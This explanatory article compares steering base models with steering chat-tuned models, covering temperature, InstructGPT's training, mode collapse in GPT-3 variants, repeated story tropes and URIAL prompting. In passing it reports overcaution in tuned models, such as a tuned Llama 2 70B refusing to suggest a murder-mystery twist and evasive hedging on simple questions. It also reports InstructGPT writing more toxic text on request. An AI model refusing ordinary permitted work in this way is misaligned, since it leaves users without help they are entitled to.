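# Steering base models and chat-tuned models: what each kind of control offers and costs

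## Two ways to control what a language model writes

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The first stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues any text a user gives it, whether a page of tax law or an argument on a web forum. Further training turns the base model into a chat-tuned model, the kind used in consumer chatbots, which treats whatever the user types as a request and replies as an assistant. Research papers often call base models "pretrained" and chat-tuned models "instruct", "instruction-tuned" or "aligned".

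Users control a base model by writing a document in which the text they want would plausibly come next. Writing this document can take longer than writing the text by hand. They can control a chat-tuned model with a one-sentence instruction, but its answers tend to drift back to one assistant's style and opinions. For that reason, some writers and researchers prefer base models despite the extra work.

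### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model takes a passage from its training text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The leading models train on trillions of tokens, according to the University of New Mexico's teaching guide *How language models are trained* (2026).

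Predicting text well takes more than a knowledge of grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he has been quietly pursuing himself. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants and knows. A base model trained on enough such text can imitate many people, most of them nothing like an assistant.

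To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If z(i) is the model's raw score for token i, then at temperature T

P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z(j)/T)

which amounts to raising the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. Say that after "The soup was" the odds of "cold" over "delicious" are 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become 16 to 1, at 2 they shrink to 2 to 1, and near zero the likelier token wins practically every time. So temperature gives a user more or less variety but no say in what kind. Turning it up helps every unlikely token, including the ones nobody wants.

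### From base model to assistant

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and InstructGPT is the standard historical example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from three sizes of OpenAI's base model GPT-3, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers.

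The labelers first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a much narrower sort of document.

The researchers next built a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked four to nine outputs. The researchers used these rankings to train the network so that the gap between two answers' scores would match the log odds of a labeler preferring one to the other. A gap of 2.2, for instance, means odds of about 9 to 1.

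In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its fine-tuned starting point, and the researchers mixed in some pretraining text to limit drops in performance on standard benchmarks. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have since varied it. According to the University of New Mexico guide, Anthropic published a method in which an AI system supplies the preference judgments, working from written principles.

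Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, which includes several examples of the desired behavior. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

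The 71% figure is the better one for comparing the two kinds of control, although fairly little effort went into prompting GPT-3. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team then used the best one for every instruction, whatever the task. A practised user would write a new context for each task. But Ouyang and colleagues also ran the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself, and the results did not change significantly, so it's hard to attribute InstructGPT's win to unfair prompts alone. The test could not measure how similar a model's answers are across users, because a labeler who ranks a few answers to one prompt can tell which is most useful, but not whether the next thousand users would all get that answer too.

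### One bad review, written twice

Suppose someone wants a one-star restaurant review in the voice of a bad-tempered regular and types "Write a grumpy one-star review of an Italian restaurant". A base model treats that sentence as the opening of an unknown document, quite possibly a list of writing exercises, so it may add more exercises instead of writing the review. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It returned three more story assignments, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT wrote the story.

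Newer base models behave similarly. The University of New Mexico guide tests the base and chat-tuned versions of Ministral 3 8B, a small model that the French company Mistral released in December 2025. Given the line "List three causes of World War I", the base version produced what looked like a page from a homework-help site, with user numbers and timestamps. It also kept repeating variations on one phrase, partly because the temperature was set to 0.1, which encourages looping.

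GPT-3's users had learned to work around this. OpenAI had to ask its labelers to write the first instruction-style prompts because customers seldom sent any. Customers' prompts looked more like unfinished documents, such as a numbered list of baby names that stopped after "3.", or a passage followed by a parent's remark about having rephrased it for a second grader, leaving the model to write the rephrased version.

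For the review, the base-model user writes the web page where it would appear. The page includes the restaurant's name and three earlier reviews by the same customer, each with one star and a different complaint (the chairs, the bread, the waiter's shoes). The prompt ends with a new date and a single star, and contains no instructions. If it works, the model writes a fourth complaint in the same voice. If it doesn't, the model may repeat the complaint about the chairs, or finish the review and go on to write the owner's apology.

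A model trained to continue documents matches the quality of the document it gets, so dull sample reviews will probably get a dull review back. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) measured a similar effect in programming. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, OpenAI's code-writing model Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of, and the gap grew with model size.

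The user of a chat-tuned model types the request and gets a complete review of about the right length, but the voice is usually too mild. The soup is "disappointing", the service "could be improved", and the decor gets a compliment. InstructGPT already showed some of this caution. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, along with a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the cause was their instruction to labelers to reward humility about what one knows. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, the guidelines had labelers ask which output they would rather receive from a helpful customer assistant, a test that suits most requests but works poorly when the user wants something rude.

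Giving a chat-tuned model samples of the wanted voice doesn't reliably make it write in that voice. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which the chat-tuned model Qwen 3 32B wrote 1,000 posts in the style of 50 real bloggers. One method gave the model five of the blogger's posts, another gave it a description of the blogger's style extracted from such posts, and a third added contrasting examples by other people. On an automatic measure of authorship similarity, the imitations from every method scored lower against their targets than different human bloggers score against one another. The experiment didn't include a base model, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from chat tuning and how much from the difficulty of the task.

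### What the model can produce and what the user can reach

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate two reasons why a user might go away unhappy. Either the model can't generate what the user wants, or it can and the user fails to get it there. Producibility is the range and quality of the outputs a model can generate at all. Steerability is how well a user with a particular goal can guide the model to an output that meets it. To make this exact, they represent the goal as a reward function, which gives every possible output a value for that user, and split the shortfall into two gaps:

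producibility gap = best reward of any possible output − best reward of any output the model can produce

steerability gap = best reward of any output the model can produce − reward of the output the user actually gets

Suppose a perfect review scores 10. The base model could produce a 9, but this user gets only a 5 after an evening of rewriting the prompt. The chat-tuned model could produce a 7 at best, and the user gets a 6 right away. The base model then has a producibility gap of 1 and a steerability gap of 4, while the chat-tuned model has gaps of 3 and 1. This user is better off with the chat-tuned model, but a more patient prompter who can get an 8 from the base model is better off with the base model.

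Neither gap means much alone. A model that can produce only one output is nearly useless, but as Vafa and colleagues point out, it is perfectly steerable, because every user reaches its best output. In their user studies, steerability was poor throughout, for both image generators and language models. At any temperature above zero, every token has some probability, so strictly speaking a language model can produce any text. A useful definition of producibility therefore counts only outputs that appear often enough for somebody to see them.

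Other researchers use the word a little differently. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) stays close to Vafa and colleagues and evaluates whether a model reliably satisfies a wide set of specific user goals. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) measure how far a model's answers can be moved. They add statements of principle to the instructions that precede a conversation, ask the model whether it would say various other things, and express the shift from its usual answers as a fraction of the distance between the two extremes. A model that is already as grumpy as possible can't score above zero for grumpiness on this measure, even though it would suit someone who wants grumpy text. The tests also showed that many of the chat-tuned models started well off center and moved more easily in one direction than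 in the other.

Whether a model can be steered is a separate question from whether its values are good. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), sorts the field's goals into human instructions, human preferences and human values. Steerability mostly concerns instructions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* calls a model "intent misaligned" if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, although it is capable of A and capable of telling which of the two the user wants. This definition doesn't consider whether A is a good thing to want.

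InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions did not guarantee good behavior. When instructed to be respectful, it produced less toxic text than GPT-3, but when instructed to be toxic, it produced much more. Its training also left open whose preferences should count. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues write that they had aligned the model to those labelers, to the researchers who instructed them and to OpenAI's customers, not to humanity at large. One remedy they suggest is a model that different groups could steer, by prompting or fine-tuning, to represent them.

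### A mixture of writers

A little probability helps explain why sample reviews steer a base model, and why a chat-tuned model slides back to its assistant. Treat whatever comes next as the work of one writer out of many, without knowing which:

P(text | context) = sum over possible writers of P(text | writer, context) × P(writer | context)

A "writer" here could be a person, a fictional character or the house style of a website. In the formula, the context supplies the subject and changes how much weight each writer gets.

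*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) gave an influential version of this idea. In its theoretical setting, the examples in a prompt reveal a hidden "concept", and with enough examples the right concept outweighs the others, provided it is distinct enough from them. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the same formula, with an integral over concepts in place of the sum, and restate it as odds between two concepts. The odds after reading the prompt equal the odds beforehand (the prior odds) multiplied by the strength of the evidence.

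If the writer must be either the bad-tempered reviewer or the assistant, and each sample review is ten times as probable from the reviewer as from the assistant, then each sample multiplies the reviewer's odds by ten.

| Sample reviews in the prompt | Reviewer's odds, starting even | Reviewer's odds, starting 1,000 to 1 behind | Probability of the reviewer, starting 1,000 to 1 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
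| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

If the odds of getting the desired output start even, one sample is nearly enough. If they start at 1,000 to 1 against, the first two samples make almost no difference that a user would notice, the third makes the odds even, and the fourth seems to change the output suddenly. A user who stops after two would wrongly conclude that samples don't work on this model.

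The even start represents a base model but makes it look better than it is, because a real base model spreads its probability over a vast number of writers. The lopsided start represents a chat-tuned model. *The persona selection model* formally describes post-training as updating a distribution over personas, with each training example treated as evidence about what the assistant is like. The result is still a distribution, so a long enough context can shift it again.

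The chat-tuned model has an advantage that the table leaves out. An instruction is also context, and post-training gives a plain description of the wanted writer a lot of weight. But there is also an extra candidate for the writer, the assistant imitating a grumpy reviewer. People often give assistants samples to imitate, so a prompt full of samples fits the imitating assistant about as well as it fits a real grumpy reviewer. The likelihood ratio between the two is then close to 1 to 1, and more samples hardly help. This would be consistent with the result for the 50 bloggers, though it's only a guess.

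All of this is an illustration and does not describe the network itself. The table assumes that every sample adds the same amount of evidence, but a third complaint from the same customer adds less than the first. Bigelow and colleagues find that the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, roughly in proportion to that number raised to a power below one. If the power were one half (a made-up value), reaching even odds from 1,000 to 1 against would take nine samples instead of three.

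There is also direct evidence against the strict Bayesian reading. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a consistent Bayesian learner can draw the next data point from its own prediction and update on it, and its predictions should not change on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and found that the language models they tested violated it. They consider the Bayesian hypothesis falsified.

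One experiment suggests that something like the weights exists. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a language model's internal state as a blend of the states typical of three personas. By the end of a run of statements from one persona, that persona's coefficient in the blend averaged 0.96, where 1 would mean that persona alone. But nobody knows the true prior over personas for a model trained on ordinary text, so a figure like 1,000 to 1 for the starting odds can't be checked.

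## GPT-3 before and after instruction tuning: the observations of 2022

In 2022 anyone with an OpenAI account could run a base model, davinci (the original GPT-3), side by side with text-davinci-002, a newer GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had already shown that labelers preferred a tuned model's answers. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, studied what happened when the same prompt was run many times. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which Conjecture published on November 8, 2022, reported the results.

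The term "mode collapse" comes from research on image generators. In a language model, it means that probability is concentrated on a few outputs when many would be acceptable. The post is a collection of examples, mostly screenshots, so it is better evidence that mode collapse can happen than of how often it does.

### The same answer again

One of the prompts was "Are bugs real?" At a temperature of 1, davinci's responses varied widely, while text-davinci-002 produced close copies of one short essay, which began with the claim that there was no one answer to the question. text-davinci-002 assigned most tokens an extremely high probability, often above 99%, so resampling changed very little. The prompt "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same essay.

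The example is less extreme than it looks. When readers re-ran the bare question, the evasive opening had a probability of about 36%, though one reader had guessed 90% from the post. About half the time, the model simply answered that bugs are real. Adding five words before the question, "Please answer clearly and concisely", produced a straight answer more than 95% of the time.

Janus at first suspected that the fine-tuning data contained many even-handed answers to controversial questions and that the model had overlearned the pattern. The model's fiction made this harder to believe. Earlier that year, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and had retained a lawyer. Janus had text-davinci-002 tell the lawyer's side as a greentext, a format from the web forum 4chan made up of short first-person lines. The lawyer kept walking out just as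 the story was getting started. When Janus restarted from a slightly later line, the ending was much the same, except that the Google employee was usually "disappointed" or "relieved" and once "crestfallen". OpenAI's training examples can't have included many 4chan stories about chatbots' lawyers, so the narrowing of the model's outputs had apparently spread far beyond the material that caused it.

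The results of the random-number test are easier to measure. The prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and ended just before the number, so the next-token probabilities gave the whole distribution at once. The distribution for davinci was fairly flat, with slightly more probability on 42, while the one for text-davinci-002 had a tall spike at 97. Small changes in wording usually didn't change the top number. A completely different prompt often changed it, usually to 33 or 42. The top number's probability ranged from roughly 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% for each number in an even distribution.

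People are also bad at picking random numbers, so a model that imitates a person should be somewhat uneven. To rule out this explanation, Janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. The tuned model then gave the highest number the most probability. One reader later checked a six-sided die and found more than 73% on the six, where a fair die gives 17%. The researchers West and Potts have since tested models on random numbers and simple games more systematically.

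### Turning up the temperature

When Janus raised the temperature setting on the question about bugs, the answers barely changed at 1.4. At 1.9 they soon degenerated into nonsense, but they followed the usual essay up to the first nonsense token. This is evidence against the suggestion, made by some people who heard about the earlier results, that tuning had merely lowered the model's effective temperature. If it had, raising the setting should have undone the effect.

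The temperature formula explains this. Suppose the next token of the essay has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share almost all of the remaining 1%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share one part in a million. These probabilities are invented, but GPT-3's vocabulary does contain about 50,000 tokens.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.4 | Temperature 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay's next token | 99% | 93% | 72% |
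| Ten sensible alternatives, together | 1% | 7% | 19% |
| 50,000 nonsensical tokens, together | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 8.5% |

At temperature 1.9, the essay's token is still sampled most of the time, but about one token in twelve is nonsense, which is enough to ruin most sentences. The sensible alternatives have become 19 times more likely, and the nonsense about 85,000 times more likely. No temperature gives a user the sensible alternatives without the nonsense.

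Temperature also leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. Lowering it far enough would make davinci answer 42 every time, but no temperature would make 97 its top choice. OpenAI probably didn't build text-davinci-002 from davinci, which weakens this comparison. In a footnote to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus names another base model, code-davinci-002, as the likelier starting point. But code-davinci-002's random-number predictions were typically very similar to davinci's, and they too appeared uncorrelated with those of text-davinci-002.

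Janus also considered deleting any token that was too likely and redistributing its probability among the rest. This would sometimes work, because the sensible alternatives were mostly still near the top of the list, though with tiny probabilities. However, some tokens should be nearly certain, such as the second half of a long word. Deciding which near-certain tokens to delete takes some knowledge of what the text means.

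### Attractors

The model kept returning to the same essay, which high confidence at each step doesn't fully explain. Janus used "attractor", a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems, for a state that the text reliably reaches even after someone pushes it off course.

To demonstrate an attractor, Janus worked at a temperature near zero, changing a few words in the middle of the essay about bugs and having the model continue from there. The first edit replaced a single word. The continuation fit the change grammatically, then ended as before by leaving the question to each individual. Next, Janus inserted the claim that some people believe in bugs because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The last sentence still matched the original word for word. It took several more edits to get a continuation that ended differently, concluding that bugs are probably real, and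 the model was just as confident in that one. Janus had found no corresponding attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures.

The main way to steer a base model is to change the context and let the change affect everything that follows. Near an attractor, however, an edit affects only the next sentence or so, and the rest of the text stays the same.

Janus was inclined to see this as goal-directed, as if the model were heading for a particular ending. One reader objected that the evidence was thin, because the middle of the essay only sets one opinion against another and has no bearing on the last sentence, so the model could return to its template without planning.

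Janus heard of a stranger case second-hand from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop RLHF. While Christiano was at OpenAI, the company accidentally overtrained a GPT model on a reward for positive sentiment, and every story the model continued then ended up at a wedding party. The transition was usually reasonable, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding party.

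### Prompts that brought the variety back

Even text-davinci-002 gave varied output for some prompts. When Janus set up the random-number request as a Python interpreter session, the distribution of answers became relatively flat, flatter than davinci's but not as flat as code-davinci-002's. Putting the same code in a chat conversation made the distribution uneven again.

Varied examples also helped. Riley Goodside, known for prompting experiments, had asked GPT-3 to describe the shapes of letters and got repeated rearrangements of rectangles and straight and curved lines. Janus recognized the style of text-davinci-002 and wrote a few-shot prompt that described each letter differently. The model then described other letters fairly accurately, which its earlier repetitive answers had suggested it couldn't do.

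Questions and instructions were the formats most likely to cause collapse, but prompts that gave the model something to copy were also risky. When given a summary to work from, text-davinci-002 tended to repeat it almost verbatim, while davinci did so much less. A user who wanted variety therefore did best by treating the tuned model like a base model and giving it a document or a set of examples instead of a request. This recovered some of what tuning had removed, but gave up the convenience that was the reason for tuning.

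### The wrong cause

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". On November 19, eleven days after publishing it, Janus issued a correction because several credible sources had reported that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF.

The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI listed text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model, and the InstructGPT paper's method is RLHF. OpenAI mentioned in a side note in one of its blog posts that the versions on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method". Janus had talked about the model's behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. In the correction, Janus apologized for helping to spread the error.

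Later that month OpenAI published that it had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers people had written and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It used RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003. RLHF could still have contributed indirectly to text-davinci-002's repetitiveness. According to Jan Leike of OpenAI, the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF and already repeated themselves, fine-tuning on their outputs would have taught text-davinci-002 to do the same. OpenAI didn't specify how it had trained them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether this had happened.

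### Measuring the spread

In March 2023 a second post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It measured the entropy of their random numbers, which is high when the probability is spread out and low when it is concentrated:

entropy = − sum over all numbers i of P(i) × log2 P(i)

The entropy is 6.7 bits when all 101 numbers are equally likely. It falls to 2.9 bits if one number has a probability of 70% and the others share the rest evenly.

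On Janus's original prompt, the spike at 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, the model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. On another prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, but this is weaker evidence because text-davinci-002 seems not to have answered with a number in the right range. Across two of Janus's prompts and two new ones, the base model did not consistently have more entropy than the tuned models. The new prompts, a Python session and a terminal command, were unlikely to reveal a collapse, because Janus had already reported that the tuned model's numbers were fairly well spread in a Python session. Early attempts to rewrite these prompts as questions and answers produced no collapse either.

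They also re-ran the story about LaMDA's lawyer on davinci. In six of ten continuations the lawyer left or announced that he was leaving, three got stuck repeating themselves, and one did neither. So the ending was already likely before any tuning. However, the temperature was 0.3, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into about 100 to 1 and would make any model's output look less varied.

According to the post, RLHF might preserve more variety than ordinary fine-tuning because it usually includes a penalty for straying from an earlier model, and a model that stays close to a varied one has to remain fairly varied itself. The argument is weaker for InstructGPT, because its penalty kept the model close to the fine-tuned version, which may already have lost variety. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released after the Conjecture researchers had written their post, showed a clear case of the opposite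 effect, with lower entropy after RLHF and probabilities that matched the facts less well. The researchers added this to the post and still claimed only that they knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had experimented with GPT-3 poetry for years, accepted that Janus's particular examples might not replicate but thought the follow-up was measuring the wrong thing. Next-token entropy can be high even when the text always ends up in the same place. Similarly, a chess grandmaster facing a mediocre player may have many equally good moves, all of which lead to victory. The model whose text kept arriving at wedding parties might well have had ordinary entropy at every step, since many different sequences of tokens can lead to a wedding.

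Gwern's own evidence came from an evening of writing Japanese waka verse with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card sentiment and not one usable poem, while text-davinci-002 changed topics and even verse forms without trouble. Gwern ranked davinci as the most varied of the three models and text-davinci-003 as the least. This ranking is one person's judgment of unpublished samples, and it conflicts with the measurements on random numbers, but both may be right, because a model can spread its random numbers well and still write only one kind of poem.

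Gwern suggested that a better measure would be to compare whole texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. One of the researchers replied that they had tried this and given up because similar continuations had embeddings that were far apart. The researcher added that the post was never meant to deny mode collapse.

### One best answer or one writer

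The comments on Janus's post contain two accounts of what tuning had done. Christiano argued that much of the narrowing is deliberate, because a tuned model is meant to do what the user asked as well as it can rather than sample from possible worlds. If someone asks whether a claim is true and the model's probability for it is 80%, the answer should be "probably" every time. A model that samples would answer "yes" to four users out of five and "no" to the fifth. Users of base models usually turn the temperature down to avoid such results, which causes other problems, such as loops.

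Christiano also listed the drawbacks. The models of 2022 weren't good enough to answer "probably" reliably and would more likely answer "yes" every time. Some users want variety because they will pick the best of several drafts. The tuned model is also worse at producing plausible continuations of ordinary text. Christiano thought OpenAI should offer both kinds of model and improve the tuned one until few people needed the other.

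Random numbers are an awkward case for this defense because no single answer is best. Christiano's explanation was that the reward model scores each answer separately, regardless of how often the language model gives it. If 97 scores even slightly higher than the other numbers, always answering 97 earns the highest reward, unless a penalty offsets the gain. OpenAI didn't use reinforcement learning on text-davinci-002, but the labelers who rated its training examples from 1 to 7 also judged one answer at a time.

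Gwern's account fits the mixture formula. Much of a base model's variety comes from its uncertainty about which writer it is continuing. Human feedback rewards one kind of writer, so after enough feedback the model gives that writer nearly all the weight before it sees a prompt. Gwern described this writer as an obedient, dull clerk whose character came more from carelessly assembled training data than from design.

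This explains the Python interpreter result rather well. The clerk's opinions are settled, but the output of a random-number program is uncertain to any observer, and human feedback presumably rarely covered Python sessions. It explains the fair die less well, because a roll is just as uncertain and the model still put most of its probability on six. It's also unclear why an obedient clerk would favor the number 97. Christiano's other suggestion, that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to stick to the answer that was already most likely, doesn't explain 97 either, because the base models leaned toward 42.

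The two accounts lead to different remedies. Gwern proposed training the model with a label for each human rater, so that a user could later ask for an invented rater's answer. If asked for a number between 1 and 10, invented raters 101 and 102 should each give a fresh one. Christiano was less attached to the base model's mixture of writers. When a reader regretted the loss of many different human goals, Christiano replied that drawing a goal at random from web text is a poor way to respect that diversity, and that people would rather choose the goal themselves.

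For a while OpenAI sold both base and instruction-tuned models. But in March 2023, according to a comment under *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, it was withdrawing access to code-davinci-002 and apparently had no plans to offer the base version of GPT-4.

### From Amara to Elias

The first larger study of the problem in fiction used only tuned models. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, 1,458 from each. The prompts asked for a story, a folktale or a political allegory by a particular kind of author, and they varied the audience and the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. The oldest model, davinci-instruct-beta, had been through instruction tuning only. The second was text-davinci-003, and the third was gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free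 version of ChatGPT.

A program then grouped stories that shared vocabulary. For the two older models, it found no coherent topic in most of the stories. For gpt-3.5-turbo, it found many tight groups, including one defined by the words "kofi, tree, village, man". Names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred whatever kind of author the prompt described. Hamilton suspects that too much alignment training caused the repetition. The study included no base model, so it is unclear how much variety the first round of tuning had already removed. The results are some evidence against blaming RLHF alone, because text-davinci-003 had also been trained with RLHF and didn't repeat itself the way gpt-3.5-turbo did.

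Newer models have the same problem in a more extreme form. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave five versions of the request "Write a story" to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words, about half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. Of the stories by Claude Haiku 4.5, 56% had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". These prompts give no direction, so they test default behavior, but the researchers saw similar results with more complex prompts.

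The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 model, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in contemporary novels, and it is rare in the pretraining data too. Even in the post-training data, fewer than 4% of stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8% in the data for a stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and 11% in the reinforcement learning data. Much of the other post-training fiction involved copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that the model learned to avoid those and used lighthouse keepers as a safe alternative, but they haven't tested this.

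## Base models made to act as assistants without retraining

Developers train chat-tuned models to be assistants, so base models should compare worst with them on this task. Because the target is well defined, researchers can measure how much they must add to a base model to reach it. Ouyang and colleagues gave a base model a short prefix with a few examples, and labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Later attempts came much closer with a page of text or a few hundred thousand extra numbers.

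### A page of text

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) presented URIAL, a prompt that makes a base model answer questions. The prompt introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, and then gives three sample exchanges. In one, a user wants to torture a friend who stole some money, and the assistant declines and suggests talking to someone. In the other two, users ask how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and what types of renewable energy there are. The real question goes at the end, under the same heading as the samples, so the most likely continuation is another answer. The prompt is 671 words long and stays the same for every question.

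The style of the sample answers matters a great deal. Lin and colleagues noticed that people often disliked a base model's plain answers, even error-free ones, so they rewrote the samples to resemble ChatGPT's answers, with a greeting, a numbered list and a friendly summary.

They tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 graded 800 of the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the other 200 for safety. Meta's base model Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer template, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Its chat-tuned version averaged 4.47. With URIAL, stronger base models outscored their official tuned versions, Mistral 7B by 4.63 to 4.44 and Llama 2 70B by 4.74 to 4.67. URIAL also avoided some side effects of tuning. The tuned Mistral answered incorrectly that Facebook had not changed its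 name, while the prompted base model answered correctly, and the tuned Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

However, these grades partly measure style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares two copies of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on 1,000 general assistant-style examples and the other on 1,000 math problems. The math-tuned copy solved more math problems, but GPT-4o preferred the other copy's answers, many of which were wrong. URIAL's samples prompt the model to answer in the style that such a judge likes. People seem to like it too, since their preferences agreed with the automated grades 87.8% of the time, but this agreement is weak evidence that the answers are correct. Lin and colleagues found the prompted models weak at coding and math, and they don't recommend URIAL as a replacement for tuning for those tasks.

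### Follow-up questions

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10.

| Model | First answer, base with URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, base with URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
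| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

With URIAL, the first two models, which Lin and colleagues had used, give first answers that score about as well as those of versions tuned in 2023. Tuning had improved by the time of Llama 3 and GPT-4, whose tuned versions scored more than a point and a half higher than the older tuned models. The first answers from their prompted base models scored only slightly higher than those from the older base models.

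The follow-up scores are worse, partly because URIAL's samples all stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the samples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. Adding more samples stopped improving first answers somewhere between 10 and 30 samples. Choosing samples carefully helped more. Searching 100 candidates for the best fourth sample raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61, and adding two more samples raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version.

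Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the prompt separately. The description of the assistant made no clear difference. With Mistral 7B v0.2, sample answers without their questions worked almost as well as the full samples (6.94 against 6.99), while questions without answers did worse than no samples. Pairing each question with an answer to a different kind of question cut the score to 4.13. Apparently, the samples work mainly by showing what an answer looks like, but an answer paired with a question has to suit that kind of question.

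Much of URIAL's success came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to zero and penalized repeated tokens. With those settings and no prompt beyond the question, the same Mistral base model scored 6.61, compared with 7.00 when URIAL was added. Raising the temperature to 1 hurt the base model, with or without URIAL, but barely affected the tuned one. This is a problem for anyone who chose a base model for its varied output, because the settings that make it a decent assistant also remove most of that variety.

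Prompting can still make better use of a few good examples. On first answers, Llama 3.1 8B did as well with 20 to 30 examples in its prompt as after fine-tuning on 2,000 or more. But fine-tuning also improved its follow-up answers, even though the training examples had no follow-ups. Adding more of the same examples to the prompt made follow-up answers worse.

### Does tuning teach only a format?

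If a page of text can replace so much of tuning, perhaps tuning doesn't teach very much. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already proposed this in *LIMA* as the "superficial alignment hypothesis". They suggested that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

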